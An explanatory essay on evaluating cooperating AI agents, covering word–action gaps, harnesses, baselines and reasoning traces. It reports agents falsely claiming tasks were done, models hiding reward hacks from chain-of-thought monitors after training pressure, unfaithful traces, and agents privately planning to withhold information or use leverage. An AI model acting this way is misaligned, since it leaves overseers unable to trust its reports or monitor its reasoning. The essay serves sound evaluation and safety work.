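An evaluator who blames an agent's failure on some obstacle should name the obstacle, remove it and show that the agent then succeeds. GPT-4 passed this kind of test when it began to alternate after predicting its partner's move. Llama-3 still chose badly after researchers told it what its partner would play, so it failed a similar test.

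Removing the obstacle sometimes changes what the evaluator is testing. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a model may have an ability inside a harness that it lacks alone, much as a person with a notebook can remember more. A claim about cooperation should therefore say whether it describes the model alone or the model with its harness. For example, Du and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 can coordinate on shared code inside Relic, but not the same claim without that qualification.

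Human habits can bias these judgments in both directions. People readily see human motives in fluent text, but they may also dismiss an ability because a machine exercises it in an unfamiliar way. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) includes a case study of how a human reference point can distort the interpretation of results. An evaluator who expects cooperative agents to talk as human colleagues do might mark down a pair that exchanges no messages but writes working code.

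### One hundred episodes

An invented example shows why separate scores for words and actions aren't enough. Two agents, X and Y, each play 100 episodes of a game with two options. In every episode, the evaluator records whether the agent described the right move and whether it made that move.

| Agent's description | Episodes | Right actions by X | Right actions by Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 80 | 40 (50%) | 48 (60%) |
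| Wrong | 20 | 10 (50%) | 2 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 50 (50%) | 50 (50%) |

Agents X and Y both have a verbal score of 80% and an action score of 50%, a difference of 30 points. The tool-use study's gap would also be 30 for both, because it subtracts one kind of mismatch from the other (40 − 10 for X and 32 − 2 for Y).

The agents nevertheless behave differently. X makes the right move half the time whether its description is right or wrong, so the description doesn't help an evaluator predict the move. Y is six times as likely to make the right move after a correct description as after a wrong one.

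A real evaluator should be cautious about X, because 20 wrong descriptions is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between X's two rates runs from about −24 to +24 percentage points. Narrowing it to 10 points either way would take about 600 episodes with the same mix of right and wrong descriptions.

Y's result doesn't prove that its descriptions guide its moves, either. An easy episode could produce both a good description and a good move. The evaluator could compare episodes of similar difficulty or, better, insert a wrong description into Y's prompt. If Y's moves follow the inserted text, its descriptions affect its moves.

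### Running the evaluation

Evaluators have to compare an agent's words and actions from the same episode, but asking the agent a question can change its move. GPT-4, for example, played better when it had to make a prediction before moving. Okcu and colleagues avoided this problem by questioning their maze agent in separate runs of the model, so the questions couldn't influence its moves. Other evaluators can do the same by copying the agent's context just before a decision and adding the question only to the copy.

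Evaluators should also run a second set of episodes that leaves the answer in the agent's context. In the copied version, where the agent can't see its answer, a mismatch between answer and action shows that the model gives incompatible answers to two prompts. If the mismatch persists when the agent can see its answer, the agent is failing to use information in its context.

Evaluators should report how often agents act correctly after a correct statement and after an incorrect one, with the number of episodes behind each rate. They can't calculate regret when nobody knows the best policy, as in most coding work. Riemer and colleagues note that total reward can replace regret, because the two differ only by a constant when agents face the same partner.

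Scores also need baselines for comparison. Testing one agent working alone, with the same budget and checks, shows whether the model can do the work at all. A simple program is a useful second baseline. Random moves produced fewer deadlocks than any model did in the dining philosophers test. A player that ignored its assigned announcements would have broken about two-thirds of them without intending to deceive.

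If the team does worse than the solo agent, the evaluator can automate one side of the exchange, as the company experiment did with requests and replies. The automated side should send messages at about the rate that agents do. Otherwise an agent may fail because it has more messages to handle, which is one explanation for o3-mini's poor results.

Changing the partner tests whether the agent adapts or merely has a habit that suits one partner. To check whether a set of partners can reveal the difference, Riemer and colleagues propose taking the best policy against one partner, playing it against another from the same set, and averaging the regret over many such draws.

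Suppose each partner in Rock, Paper, Scissors repeats a single move. Always playing Paper is the best policy against Rock, but it scores 1 point less than a win against Paper and 2 points less against Scissors. Averaged over the three partners, its regret (the gap between its score and the best possible score) is 1 point a round, so an agent that doesn't adapt will do visibly badly. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with partners who always cooperate or always defect, an agent that always defects has zero regret, because defecting is the best reply to both. A perfect score in that game would not show that the agent had noticed its partner's behavior.

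Evaluators also need to vary the harness, preferably one part at a time. A reminder of the plan, access to the partner's files and a clearer goal each address a different possible cause, but a successful remedy doesn't establish the cause. Funke and colleagues make a relevant distinction between mechanisms that are sufficient for a task and those that are necessary. The bonus was enough to make o3 more helpful, but a sentence explaining that senders keep their copies might have worked as well.

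Finally, the evaluator should check promises and reports against the files. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues (2026) in which agents reported tasks as completed when the state of the system showed otherwise. In coding tasks, the evaluator has to check each agent's own branch before the merge, because a faulty merge can make an honest report look false. It also helps to record when the agent kept the promise and whether it warned its partner of a change of plan.

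The share of promises kept can be misleading by itself. An agent that promises nothing never breaks its word, and the Claude agents in the dinner game became more honest mainly by announcing that they wouldn't cooperate. Evaluators should therefore report the number of promises and the group's result alongside the share.

### How far to trust a reasoning trace

Reasoning traces seem to let evaluators skip much of this work, because they are words the model writes on its way to an action. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* (CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for a reasoning trace) that reading traces can catch far more reward hacking than watching actions and outputs alone. Reward hacking means earning a reward by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. GPT-4o could monitor the traces of o3-mini, a stronger model.

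Traces can also leave out what determined an answer. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which the correct answer always came first in the prompt's examples. Models picked up the pattern but gave other reasons for their choices. When Chen and colleagues (2025) planted hints in prompts, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of traces. Similarly, human participants in experiments by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) confidently gave reasons that demonstrably had not caused their choices.

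An agent's written reasoning can influence its action without fully explaining it. In the maze experiment, transplanted reasoning changed the agent's moves, but the agent's preference had usually settled long before a choice appeared in the text.

Training can make reasoning traces less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Hacking-related wording fell by 61%, but features associated with reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

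If the 26% rise in those features means 26% more hacks, the figures imply the following for every 100 hacks at the start.

| | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacks mentioned in the trace | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, silent hacks quadrupled while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. The 61% measures the fall in suspicious wording, so the model may have kept mentioning most of its hacks but in fewer or less obvious words. Hacking would have appeared to fall by more than half to a monitor that counted suspicious phrases, though a careful reader would still have caught nearly two-thirds of the hacks at the end, compared with 89% at the start.

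In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop in the first run.

How much weight a reasoning trace deserves therefore depends partly on the model's training history. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says that OpenAI seems to have avoided training against the chain of thought, and that its models seem quite willing to describe an intention to misbehave. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that Gemini models control what they write in their traces better than OpenAI's models do. A model with that ability could leave out a plan if it had a reason to.

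These differences complicate comparisons between developers. In the company experiment, o3 often wrote privately about withholding or leverage, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Part of the contrast could reflect how candid each model's private writing was. Candor probably isn't the main explanation, because o3's groups really were short of information, and o3-mini, also from OpenAI, almost never wrote about withholding or leverage. But an evaluator couldn't have ruled it out without the record of what the agents sent.

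New designs may make reasoning traces even less informative. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets a model reason outside the usual sequence of written steps. Readers could then see less of its reasoning. According to *anthropic has some alignment problems*, a newsletter post from September 2026, nobody had reported this as a problem with Astra in practice.

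If an agent's trace contains a plan to withhold information, evaluators have good reason to look for withholding in its actions. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence of good faith, since the model may have learned not to write its plans down. Even an apparent confession needs checking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, invented a motive for an announcement that the researchers had assigned to it.

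### Choosing a measure for the purpose

To judge capability, evaluators need to know what an agent can do under good conditions. The right evidence is successful action, repeated often enough to rule out luck, in the best harness that doesn't do the coordinating itself. If an agent describes cooperation correctly but doesn't carry it out, that is a reason to try another harness, but not yet evidence that the agent can cooperate.

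Evaluators should give more weight to words when the ability would be dangerous, such as coordinating an attack with other agents. A correct plan should worry them even if the agent fails to carry it out, because someone else may build a harness that lets it succeed. Changing only the harness more than doubled the number of coding tasks that pairs of Claude Opus 4.6 agents solved.

Someone deciding whether to deploy a team needs to know the whole system's success rate with the harness, partners and workload it will have in use. X and Y look equally unreliable by this measure, since both succeed 50% of the time. Their descriptions matter only if somebody will use them. If a reviewer could spot and reject every wrong description before the agent acted, Y's success rate in the remaining episodes would rise to 60%, but X's would stay at 50%, so paying for the review would be a waste of money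 for X.

Episodes in which words and actions disagree are the most useful for diagnosis. Suppose X gave a correct description but made the wrong move in 40 episodes. To test whether X had the knowledge but wasn't using it, the evaluator should replay these episodes twice, once with X's own description in the prompt and once unchanged, and credit the description only with the difference. If X chooses by something like a coin flip, it would make the right move in about 20 of the unchanged replays, so 30 right moves with the description would be an improvement of about 10.
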